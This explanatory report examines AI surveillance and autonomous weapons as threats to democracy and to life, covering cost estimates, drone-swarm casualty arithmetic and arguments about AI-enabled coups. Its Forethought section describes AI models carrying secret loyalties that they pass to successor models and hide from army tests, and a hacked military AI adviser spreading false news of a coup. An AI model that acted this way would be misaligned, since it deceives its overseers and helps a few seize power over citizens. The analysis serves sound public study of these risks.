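# AI surveillance and autonomous weapons as threats to democracy and to human life

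## Surveillance, autonomous weapons and the two harms

AI surveillance uses artificial intelligence to identify people or interpret what they say and do, work that once needed human analysts. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People who worry about what governments might do with AI often mention the two together. When the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to allow two uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists them as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

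AI surveillance is a way of learning about people and autonomous weapons are a way of killing them, but both take over work that used to need a great many people. Surveillance needed clerks, translators and analysts, and weapons needed soldiers.

### Collecting, identifying, interpreting

Surveillance has three steps. First, an agency collects information, such as camera footage, phone locations, messages or payments. It then identifies people by matching a face, a voice or a number plate to a name. Finally, it interprets the information by reading the messages or following the movements and judging what they mean.

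Computers made it cheap to collect surveillance data decades ago, and image recognition has made it much cheaper to identify people and vehicles. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including number-plate readers in the United States and police vans with live facial recognition in Britain. The others are from the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Interpreting the data stayed expensive for longer because it required a person who knew the language and the context. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have now made interpretation cheap too.

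In a hypothetical city, a million people each send 50 messages a day. A police reader who spends ten seconds on each message gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so reading everything would take more than 17,000 readers every day. A police force would not hire that many, and would instead read the messages of a few hundred suspects. A language model can read all 50 million messages, as long as the police can pay for the computing.

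Elly Rostoum of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, illustrates this with an imaginary linguist at the US National Security Agency who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. The agency would save this linguist for its most important targets, and the scarcity of such people would by itself keep surveillance narrow. With software that handles every dialect at once, Rostoum writes, the marginal cost of more surveillance "approaches zero". That is probably a little overstated, because somebody still has to pay for the computing and act on the results, which will contain mistakes. If the model in the imaginary city wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, the police would have about 50,000 false alarms a day to sort through.

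Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing information about most or all of a population, without individual suspicion. A state that stores and searches everyone's phone records practises mass surveillance whether or not it uses AI. AI surveillance can also target one person, as when police run a wanted man's photograph through a face-recognition system. Most of the warnings concern mass surveillance that uses AI.

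### Finding, identifying, deciding, striking

An attack also has steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: finding an object, identifying it, deciding to attack it, and striking. Four kinds of system divide these steps between people and software in different ways.

| | Find | Identify | Decide | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Person | Person | Person | Software steers the last part of the flight |
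| AI targeting system | Software | Software proposes | Person approves | Separate weapon |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Software | Software |

A person controls a remotely piloted drone entirely through a camera and a radio link. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target a human has chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Operators mostly flew the earlier versions by hand and gave up control only at the final dive, but if the radio link failed, such as when an enemy jammed it, the software could keep pursuing the target they had selected. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross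 (ICRC) excludes this kind of "locking on" from its definition of an autonomous weapon because a person selects the target.

An AI targeting system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, and does not itself attack. Project Maven, an American military program that Rostoum cites, picks out objects and patterns in large volumes of imagery, and an ordinary piloted aircraft might carry out the strike that follows. Targeting systems and terminal guidance don't quite fit on a single scale of autonomy, because the first automates the start of an attack and the second automates the end. Both leave the decision to attack to a person, at least officially.

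In an autonomous weapon, software performs that middle step as well. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of such a weapon. According to the ICRC, a person first activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon attacks when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of tank. The machine therefore "decides" only in a figurative sense, and the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch. But the ICRC (2026) adds that this person cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

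Weapons that fit this description are old and need not contain any AI. The ICRC includes landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, though the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself. Apart from mines, militaries have generally used such weapons against military objects like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene.

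The newer concern is weapons that use AI to recognise vehicles or people over a wide area, where civilians may also be present. Russia's V2U drone may be one. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly do everything from finding a target to striking it without an operator. This account deserves some caution because it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

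### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the public argument uses a different vocabulary, about where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the American usage:

- A weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. "Fire and forget" missiles belong here, because a person identifies the target before launch.
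- A weapon has a human on the loop if it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt the attack.
- A weapon has the human out of the loop if it selects and attacks with no such supervision. People also call this full autonomy.

On-the-loop weapons are autonomous weapons that a human operator supervises. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers them as long as they can select and attack targets without further input. The value of the supervision depends on whether the operator has time to notice a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's paper, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping in combat, because machines act faster than people can think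 and people tend to trust what the machine shows them. A person who is formally in the loop, approving one target after another suggested by an AI system, could slip into the same habit.

Officials don't always use these phrases as defined above. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the department's directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this does not mean a human in the loop, since a person can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate autonomously. The official's statement is true only if deciding to launch counts as being in the loop, a standard that nearly every weapon ever made would meet.

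The same machine can also belong at two different points on the scale. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still make the final decision. Someone watching the drone fly could not tell whether this rule was in force. Just Security points out that the rule makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon by choice, and that a change of rules or settings could make it an autonomous one.

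Group targets also cause problems because they can split up. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of coordinating drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. A human chose the target, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous, but by the time it arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security, which gives this example, finds it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

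A group of government experts has been working in Geneva on a definition of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on these weapons, which decides by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, already provided that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the people planning an attack have chosen the target if they have themselves picked out a group, such as a particular formation. If they have given the machine only a category, and it works out which objects in that category to attack, then the chair considers the machine to have selected the target. The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers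 meant it for. The definition would therefore seem to cover a weapon that can choose its own targets, even where its users' rules require a person's approval.

### Two harms, and two meanings of mass casualties

Warnings about these technologies concern two harms. In democratic erosion, people already in office gradually weaken elections, courts, the press and the opposition. Unlike a coup, this may not happen on a particular date. Mass-casualty harm is death on a large scale.

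It would be natural to match surveillance with the first and weapons with the second, but either technology can contribute to either harm:

- Surveillance can erode democracy. Imagine a government that runs every face at an opposition rally through a recognition system and lets it be known that it found civil servants in the crowd. Fewer of them come to the next rally, though the police have arrested nobody. This is a chilling effect: people hold back from lawful speech or action because they believe they are watched.
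- Surveillance can contribute to mass killing. Sania and colleagues recall that Nazi Germany used IBM's technology to streamline the logistics of genocide. The machines sorted punched cards and had nothing to do with AI, but they show what organised information about a population can do in the hands of a government that means to murder part of it.
- Autonomous weapons can kill on a large scale, and this is the plainest case. An army could release thousands of armed drones over a town with a target profile that fits any adult.
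- Autonomous weapons can erode democracy, perhaps without firing a shot. A president who defies a court ruling and faces crowds in the street needs soldiers or police who are willing to clear them, and some may refuse. Armed machines that obey whoever controls them would not, and the crowds would know it.

"Mass casualties" also has two meanings. It can refer to one attack that kills many people, like the drones over the town, or to a campaign of small strikes that together kill many. A hundred strikes a day that each kill three people would kill about 110,000 people in a year.

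The number of people a single attack could kill and the death toll of a whole campaign depend on different things, so evidence about one is little help in estimating the other. The first depends on how many weapons a small group can buy, launch and control at once. The second depends more on how quickly an army finds and approves targets, how many bystanders it is prepared to kill along with them, and how long the war lasts. An AI targeting system could raise a campaign's death toll even if no autonomous weapons were used.

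### Four views and where they part

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in essays that AI could let a few people rule without the cooperation of the many they have needed until now. Others fear above all that autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing, because a handful of people could release enormous numbers of them. Sceptics answer that institutions matter more than the technology, and that the same tools do far more damage where courts, legislatures and elections are already weak. A fourth group holds that democracies need these tools to defend themselves, since their adversaries will build them anyway.

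A person can hold more than one of these views. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons for now, he also said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

Where the views do conflict, much of the disagreement is about facts. Amodei's argument holds only if people dissent less when they know AI is watching them, and if soldiers who refuse orders have been a real check on rulers, which machines would remove. The better existing laws protect people in democracies from AI surveillance, the stronger the sceptics' case. The fear of mass killing and the hope that more precise weapons will spare civilians both depend on whether AI targeting systems and drone autonomy have so far increased the killing in war. There is also disagreement about whether companies or governments should set the limits on these uses, and whether international rules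 on autonomous weapons can work when the states most able to build them would have to agree.

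## The view that AI lets a few people rule without the help of many

The argument that AI could let a few people rule alone begins with everyone who carries out a ruler's orders. It has five steps:

1. No ruler can govern alone. Rulers need soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both.
2. These people can refuse. A soldier can decline to fire, a clerk can lose a file, and a tax inspector can tip off a journalist.
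3. Even a dictator therefore has to stay within the limits of what enough of them will accept.
4. AI could do their work, and it would obey whoever controlled it unless its makers had built it to refuse some orders.
5. A ruler who had such AI would no longer need these people, so their ability to refuse would no longer protect anyone.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that autocracies today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. He thinks an autocracy that used AI instead would have no such limit. He later made a weaker claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that trained humans are "more likely" than an automated drone army to object to unlawful orders. This is easier to defend, because plenty of soldiers have obeyed unlawful orders. The argument requires only that refusals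 be common enough, or hard enough to predict, that rulers have to plan around them.

The most detailed version is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. It extends the argument to what happens after a seizure of power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because the country needs the strikers, but a ruler with an AI workforce could ignore them, and could even replace the allies who helped with the coup.

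The check on rulers could also weaken gradually. Stefan Torges, also of Forethought, argues that what matters is how few people control a decisive share of the armed forces. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) expects this number to fall by default with every person the military removes from the chain of command. His example is "loyal wingman" drones, where one crewed aircraft directs a handful of uncrewed ones.

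Suppose an air force has 1,200 aircraft with one pilot each. If the president orders it to bomb a rebellious city, 1,200 people can refuse. If each crewed aircraft leads five drones, the air force needs only 200 pilots. If software leads each group of six aircraft, and one officer on the ground gives orders to ten groups, the president has to persuade 20 people.

### Watching officials instead of replacing them

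A ruler can also keep human officials and watch them more closely. Civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't see everything they do or know what they think. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is closing this gap in politicians' knowledge. States collect more and more data on their own staff, and AI tools can combine records once kept in separate systems. A leader could then find and punish officials who seem disloyal, without automating their jobs.

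In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) writes that China's Zero Trust system cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But he says local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The officials evidently still had enough power to protect themselves.

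Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks dictators have a particular reason to want AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. A general who can win wars can also stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal but mediocre people and then govern badly. Capable, obedient software would give them a competent state without the risk of a coup.

A slower version of the argument concerns citizens in general. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson argued that a country has needed a healthy and empowered population to compete with others, and that AI could end this need. Forethought compares the result to the "resource curse", where governments that live off oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. A government that could live off taxes on AI companies might become less accountable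 for the same reason. This version is more speculative than the argument about soldiers, since it requires AI to take over much of the economy.

### From a recorded conversation to an election

AI surveillance could help entrench a government without putting soldiers in the streets. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of AI-dependent states, cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through leaders in office gathering power than through classic coups. The worry is that surveillance would make this easier through a series of effects that eventually reach elections.

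A government that expects to lose the next election could use a language model to infer what each citizen thinks. It could draw on the tax, health and licensing records it already holds, and on location and browsing data bought from private brokers. A woman who has never posted about politics might be listed as a probable critic because her phone was near two opposition rallies and her sister's messages are full of complaints about the president. Amodei thinks powerful AI might be able to produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including people who have never said so.

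The government then pressures the people on the list. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A city might have enough inspectors to visit one restaurant in twenty each year. If AI checked every tax return, hygiene report and building permit, the city could find a violation at most restaurants. It could then prosecute only the owners on the list, and each prosecution could be lawful.

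People notice who gets into trouble. A restaurant owner stops renting his back room to an opposition group. A nurse who knows about avoidable deaths in a state hospital decides not to call a newspaper, and a popular lawyer drops her plan to stand for parliament. Protests shrink, journalists lose their sources and the opposition has to run weaker candidates. Officials count the votes honestly, and the government wins because voters have heard little against it and see no strong alternative.

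Hadshar similarly warns that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any other dramatic end to democracy. Introducing an interview with her, Qureshi summarises Hadshar's view that the important question may be whether elections continue to matter at all.

The chain could break at several points. The model will misjudge people, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers must choose between punishing more harmless people and missing more real opponents. Acting on the list also takes people. An inspector has to fine the restaurant owner and a judge has to hear his appeal, and either can refuse. Lian (2026) makes this point, that "seeing is not enforcing", in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*.

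Citizens might also react with anger instead of caution, and they have AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study by Steve Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI is a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. The chain is most plausible where a government already controls its inspectors and courts and lacks only the information and labour to use them against everyone it wants to target.

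### What it would cost to listen to everyone

Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation people have in public, such as on street corners, without violating the Constitution. He says AI would make this surveillance practical, because it could transcribe and interpret the recordings and combine the results into a picture of how loyal each citizen is.

He gives no figures, but a rough calculation is possible. All of the following are assumptions:

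- A country has 50 million citizens, and its government records one hour of conversation per citizen per week.
- A human listener gets through 40 hours of recordings a week and costs $20,000 a year.
- AI transcription costs 20 cents per hour of audio.
- An hour of conversation contains about 9,000 words. A language model processes this as about 12,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which companies charge, and reading costs 50 cents per million tokens.
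- The model refers one recording in a hundred to a human checker, who spends ten minutes on it and costs as much as a listener.

The two AI prices are round numbers within the range companies have charged the public for inexpensive models. A government that ran models on its own computers might pay less.

Reviewing every recording by hand would take 1.25 million listeners and cost $25 billion a year. With AI, transcribing the recordings would cost $520 million a year, and having a model read the transcripts would cost about $16 million. The government would still need about 2,100 people, costing about $42 million a year, to check the half a million recordings the model flagged each week. The total is about $580 million a year, or less than $12 per citizen.

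If the AI prices are ten times too low, the total would be about $5.4 billion, still much less than human listeners would cost. The calculation leaves out microphones and the work of matching voices to names, which could easily cost more than the AI. It also assumes that the recordings are clear enough to transcribe, but recordings from a noisy street often wouldn't be.

The number of staff matters more to the argument than the money. A force of 1.25 million listeners would be one citizen in forty. Many would have friends and relatives among the people they listened to, and any listener could talk to a journalist. A government could fit 2,100 checkers into one large office building and choose them for their loyalty.

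### Amodei's four tools and his ranking of who might misuse them

Amodei's wider argument concerns what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies that each work independently. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He lists four ways that it could help autocrats:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by AI, might defeat any army and could also follow every citizen around.
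- **AI surveillance.** Powerful AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications, and detect disloyalty before it spreads.
- **AI propaganda.** An AI agent that had known someone for years could use what it had learned to shape that person's opinions.
- **Strategic decision-making.** A ruler could ask a "virtual Bismarck" for advice on diplomacy, war and how best to use the other three.

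Amodei also ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Non-democratic countries that host large datacentres but don't develop frontier models come third, since they could seize the datacentres and use the AI in them. AI companies have the technology and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but they come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

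Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI, but his essay still ranks them high among the possible threats because of the human-cooperation argument. Democracies have rules and norms that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the population, but those safeguards developed when such an operation needed the help of many people. He says his main fear is too few "fingers on the button", where one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This danger would be just as great if the drones were humane and never hit the wrong target.

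He considers two objections. One is that nuclear weapons would deter a country from conquering others with AI. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone invasion. And if a country were taken over through surveillance and propaganda, there might be no clear moment to retaliate.

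The idea that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal is a guess about capabilities nobody has yet seen, and Amodei says only that he isn't sure deterrence would hold. The point about there being no clear moment is a stronger reply. Even if deterrence holds, it works between states and doesn't protect citizens from their own nuclear-armed government.

The other objection is that people will develop countermeasures, such as drones that shoot down drones and better defences against hacking. Amodei answers that these would work only if the defenders had AI about as powerful as the attackers'. He doubts that such a balance of power will last by itself, because each generation of AI can help to build the next, which could let whoever is ahead extend their lead.

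Even a balance of power between countries might not help the people inside them. Amodei imagines several powers that can't defeat each other but can each repress their own population, which has no powerful AI of its own. The argument seems to depend on that lack of access. If ordinary citizens, courts and opposition parties could use models nearly as good as the government's, they could at least check its claims and prepare their own cases, though they still wouldn't have drones.

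Amodei heads Anthropic, which has a stake in this debate. It supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and would probably benefit from the limits he recommends on selling chips to China. Warnings that AI will be immensely powerful may also make the company's products sound more valuable. Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to discuss the danger from AI companies, and he ranks them last. Readers can check the steps of his argument without trusting him, but his ranking is a personal judgement and deserves more caution.

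### Forethought's three kinds of control

Forethought's report gives more weight to the danger from AI companies. It says the biggest risks come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it describes three ways AI could help them seize power.

**Singular loyalty** means that an AI workforce or armed force puts obedience to one person or a small group above the law. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, who is commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will follow some illegal orders.

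Making the law come first isn't a complete solution. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side, and a robot would have to decide between them. Armies may be reluctant to let machines make that kind of judgement.

An AI system has a **secret loyalty** if it appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The report's main concern is the head of an AI company. Today, that person would need many engineers to help build in such a loyalty, and one of them might expose the plan. If AI had replaced the engineers, the chief executive could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and eventually to the systems a company sells to the army. An inspection at the time of sale might come too late, since the models could by then be hiding the loyalty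 to pass the army's tests.

**Exclusive access** means a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. According to the report, rising costs and faster progress are likely to reduce the number of leading AI projects. Within each project, security rules could restrict the best models to a few senior people, and automation could replace the researchers who now need to use them. A small group might then have millions of AI workers much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

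The report sets out several paths from these conditions to a coup:

| Path | Who might take it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Head of state or senior officer | An automated force that puts their orders first |
| Secret loyalty | Most likely the head of an AI company | An automated force with a loyalty that testers missed |
| Hacking | A group with far better AI for hacking | An automated force with shared security flaws |
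| Secret military build-up | Head of an AI company, head of state or senior officer | AI and robots that can design and manufacture weapons |
| Conventional coup or democratic erosion | Head of state or military officers | Better AI for strategy, propaganda or hacking, but no robot soldiers |

The first three paths don't require the whole army to be automated. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, as long as the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Coups often succeed because everyone believes they have already succeeded. In one scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

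There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but according to the report, mature democracies rarely experience even attempts, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Since this protection depends on soldiers, the historical record is little guide to what would happen with an army that had none. Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This figure is best taken as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

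### What present systems can already do

Forethought's paths assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power. The report also envisions AI that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. According to the report, all three of its risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. Many of Amodei's warnings rest on a similar assumption. Other parts of the argument don't need such AI and should be considered separately.

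Surveillance requires the least advanced AI. Present systems can transcribe conversations, read messages, recognise faces and combine databases. They can be useful without outperforming a good police analyst, as long as they are cheap and right often enough. They can easily list people who have openly criticised the government, but reliably identifying people who have kept their opinions to themselves is much harder, and Amodei's version of this does depend on more powerful AI.

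Governments are at an early stage of automating officials' work. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Politicians have reasons to exaggerate such ambitions. But the head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, and seemed pleased that nobody could arrest them. Such presenters also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when she ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

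Hacking has probably changed the most since Forethought wrote its report. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, showed that leading models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. A group with exclusive access to such a model could badly damage banks or power grids. But to seize a country by the route Forethought describes, the group would also need an automated army to take over, and no country has one yet.

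The paths that involve robot armies are furthest away. Loyal-wingman drones reduce the number of pilots needed, but they can't guard a parliament building or arrest a judge. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but says robots would need significant technical progress to match humans at every task. The timing of secret loyalty is harder to estimate. According to the report, the deception that people could train into AI in April 2025 was still basic and easy to discover. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so this may be out of date.

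### The people a ruler would still need

Some later critics question whether a ruler could ever do without other people. Gunitsky argues that AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and that a ruler can't tell whether those engineers are working honestly. The engineers could delay a warning, hide a threat, or make the cameras fail on the day of a rebellion. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who were supposed to protect emperors but came to choose them.

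Most autocracies can't build leading AI systems, so they may also depend on foreigners for them. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant datacentre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the controls were lifted at the end of the month. An autocrat who had replaced officials with those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

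This is a good objection to the claim that AI would free a ruler from depending on anyone, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. A ruler who once needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers and officials, and now needs fifty engineers, can afford to make the fifty very rich. Russia already gives technology workers special benefits. After many of them fled in 2022, the government introduced subsidised mortgages and exemptions from conscription for people in the profession. The engineers could also replace the ruler with someone they preferred, who might treat the public no better.

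A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about Forethought's report, suggested that leaders who took the danger of a coup seriously might put their own allies in charge of AI companies. The commenter offered this only as something to consider, but it is a problem for any safeguard that gives a government more control over AI. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. But Steckler is writing about AI that acts against everyone's orders, and human plotters might start with official positions, money and legal authority.

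Much of the disagreement with Gunitsky is about whether AI will be able to maintain itself. Forethought's most extreme scenarios assume it will, so rulers would no longer need engineers or anyone else. Gunitsky expects people to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, although he says a prominent AI researcher told him this summer that the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

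## The view that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass killing

Autonomous weapons could kill huge numbers of people even if no ruler used them to stay in power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made this argument to governments since 2015, when he spoke at a CCW meeting in Geneva. By definition, nobody has to steer an autonomous weapon or choose its target, so one person can use as many at once as they can buy and launch.

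Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that flying about 10,000 ordinary drones on the front lines in Ukraine takes about 10,000 people. Autonomous weapons don't need pilots, so their numbers are limited by money, factories and transport instead. Russell (2022) expects the result to be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

"Selective" means the attacker could decide what kind of person to kill. Russell's examples are all males in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or all members of an ethnic or religious group. A nuclear bomb kills everyone nearby and ruins the city, but a swarm would leave the buildings standing for the attacker to use. An attacker could also increase the killing gradually, from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing any obvious line that would make other countries step in.

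Other campaigners had concentrated on accidents. When Human Rights Watch first wrote to Russell in 2013, its example was a robot that mistakes a child's toy gun for a real one. Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic mistake, because it drew attention away from how much autonomous weapons would change warfare and the balance of power. American and British diplomats argue that autonomous weapons will spare civilians by being more accurate, but accuracy doesn't help civilians if they are the target.

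In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, an arms company's chief executive presents a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills. Unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university students. According to War on the Rocks, the drones pick out students who shared certain political posts. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, and Russell says many of his colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

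Selecting victims by appearance would work worse in practice than on film. A camera can estimate age and sex imperfectly, but religion and ethnicity are often not visible. A drone that relied on appearance would miss many of its intended victims and kill many people it wasn't meant to. A government intent on massacre might accept those errors. It might also already have names and photographs from its surveillance systems, which would make the selection more accurate.

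### How the number of deaths scales

The deaths in an attack are the product of four numbers: the drones launched, the share that arrive, the share of those that strike a person, and the deaths per strike. These are invented examples:

| Drones launched | Share that arrive | Share of those that strike a person | Deaths per strike | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2,500 |
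| 10,000 | 5% | 50% | 1 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 50% | 1 | 2,500 |

Good defences cut deaths by nine tenths in the second row, but in the third the attacker cancels this out by launching ten times as many drones. Much therefore depends on whether adding a drone costs more than stopping one. The share of drones that get through can also rise with the size of the attack. A city able to shoot down 5,000 drones would stop all of an attack of 5,000, but only half of an attack of 10,000.

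The best published figures are for the number of drones produced. Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Few of these could find their own targets, and no army launches a year's production at once. Intel flew 2,018 drones together in a 2018 display, but Ukraine has used swarms of only three to eight drones in combat, according to The Cipher Brief, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Russell's argument doesn't strictly require a swarm, since drones that didn't coordinate could also kill many people, though less efficiently because they would attack the same targets.

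Estimates of how many drones reach their targets conflict. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that 75% of some types of drone never do. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from February 2025, puts the hit rate of Ukraine's cheap precision weapons above 80%. The figures may describe different drones facing different defences, or the higher one may exclude drones lost on the way. Both figures come from a battlefield where soldiers expect drones, and most of those drones had pilots.

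The other two numbers are close to guesswork. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, cites New York Times reporting that a Russian drone killed three people at a Ukrainian petrol station in July 2026. The drone's onboard AI reportedly chose the target. This strike made the news because people died, so it can't be used to estimate how many people an average strike would kill.

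The formula can still be used to check the claim of the film's fictional salesman, recounted by the Modern War Institute, that $25 million of drones could wipe out half a city. In a city of a million people, each drone could cost at most $50, even if every one arrived and killed someone. Choussat puts the price of the small drones that have changed the war in Ukraine at $500. At that price, $25 million would buy 50,000 drones, which would kill 12,500 people using the shares in the first row of the table. The salesman exaggerates about fortyfold, but 12,500 deaths would still be roughly four times the toll of the September 11 attacks.

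### When a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Calling something a weapon of mass destruction has practical effects. Treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and orbit without fully defining them. People are also more willing to go to war over them. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17% of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

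Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, cites both the treaties and the poll. The study, published by a US Air Force research centre, notes that the American government alone has used 20 definitions of the term. Kallenborn therefore asks what makes people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from others, and finds three reasons:

- They can do far more harm.
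- They can't be aimed so as to spare civilians.
- They kill by unusual means, such as disease, poison or radiation.

Kallenborn concludes that a drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction if it is armed, moves by itself and chooses its own targets. Such a swarm can pass any threshold of harm because its owner can always add more drones, and it can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Kallenborn considers these two reasons enough, even though the swarm kills with ordinary bombs and bullets. A swarm of any size wouldn't qualify if people chose its targets.

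The amount of harm a weapon could do isn't enough to make it a weapon of mass killing, because enough rifles could also pass any threshold. Unlike autonomous weapons, however, each rifle needs someone to fire it. Kallenborn similarly argues that people couldn't direct every drone in a massive swarm, so the largest swarms would probably have to be autonomous.

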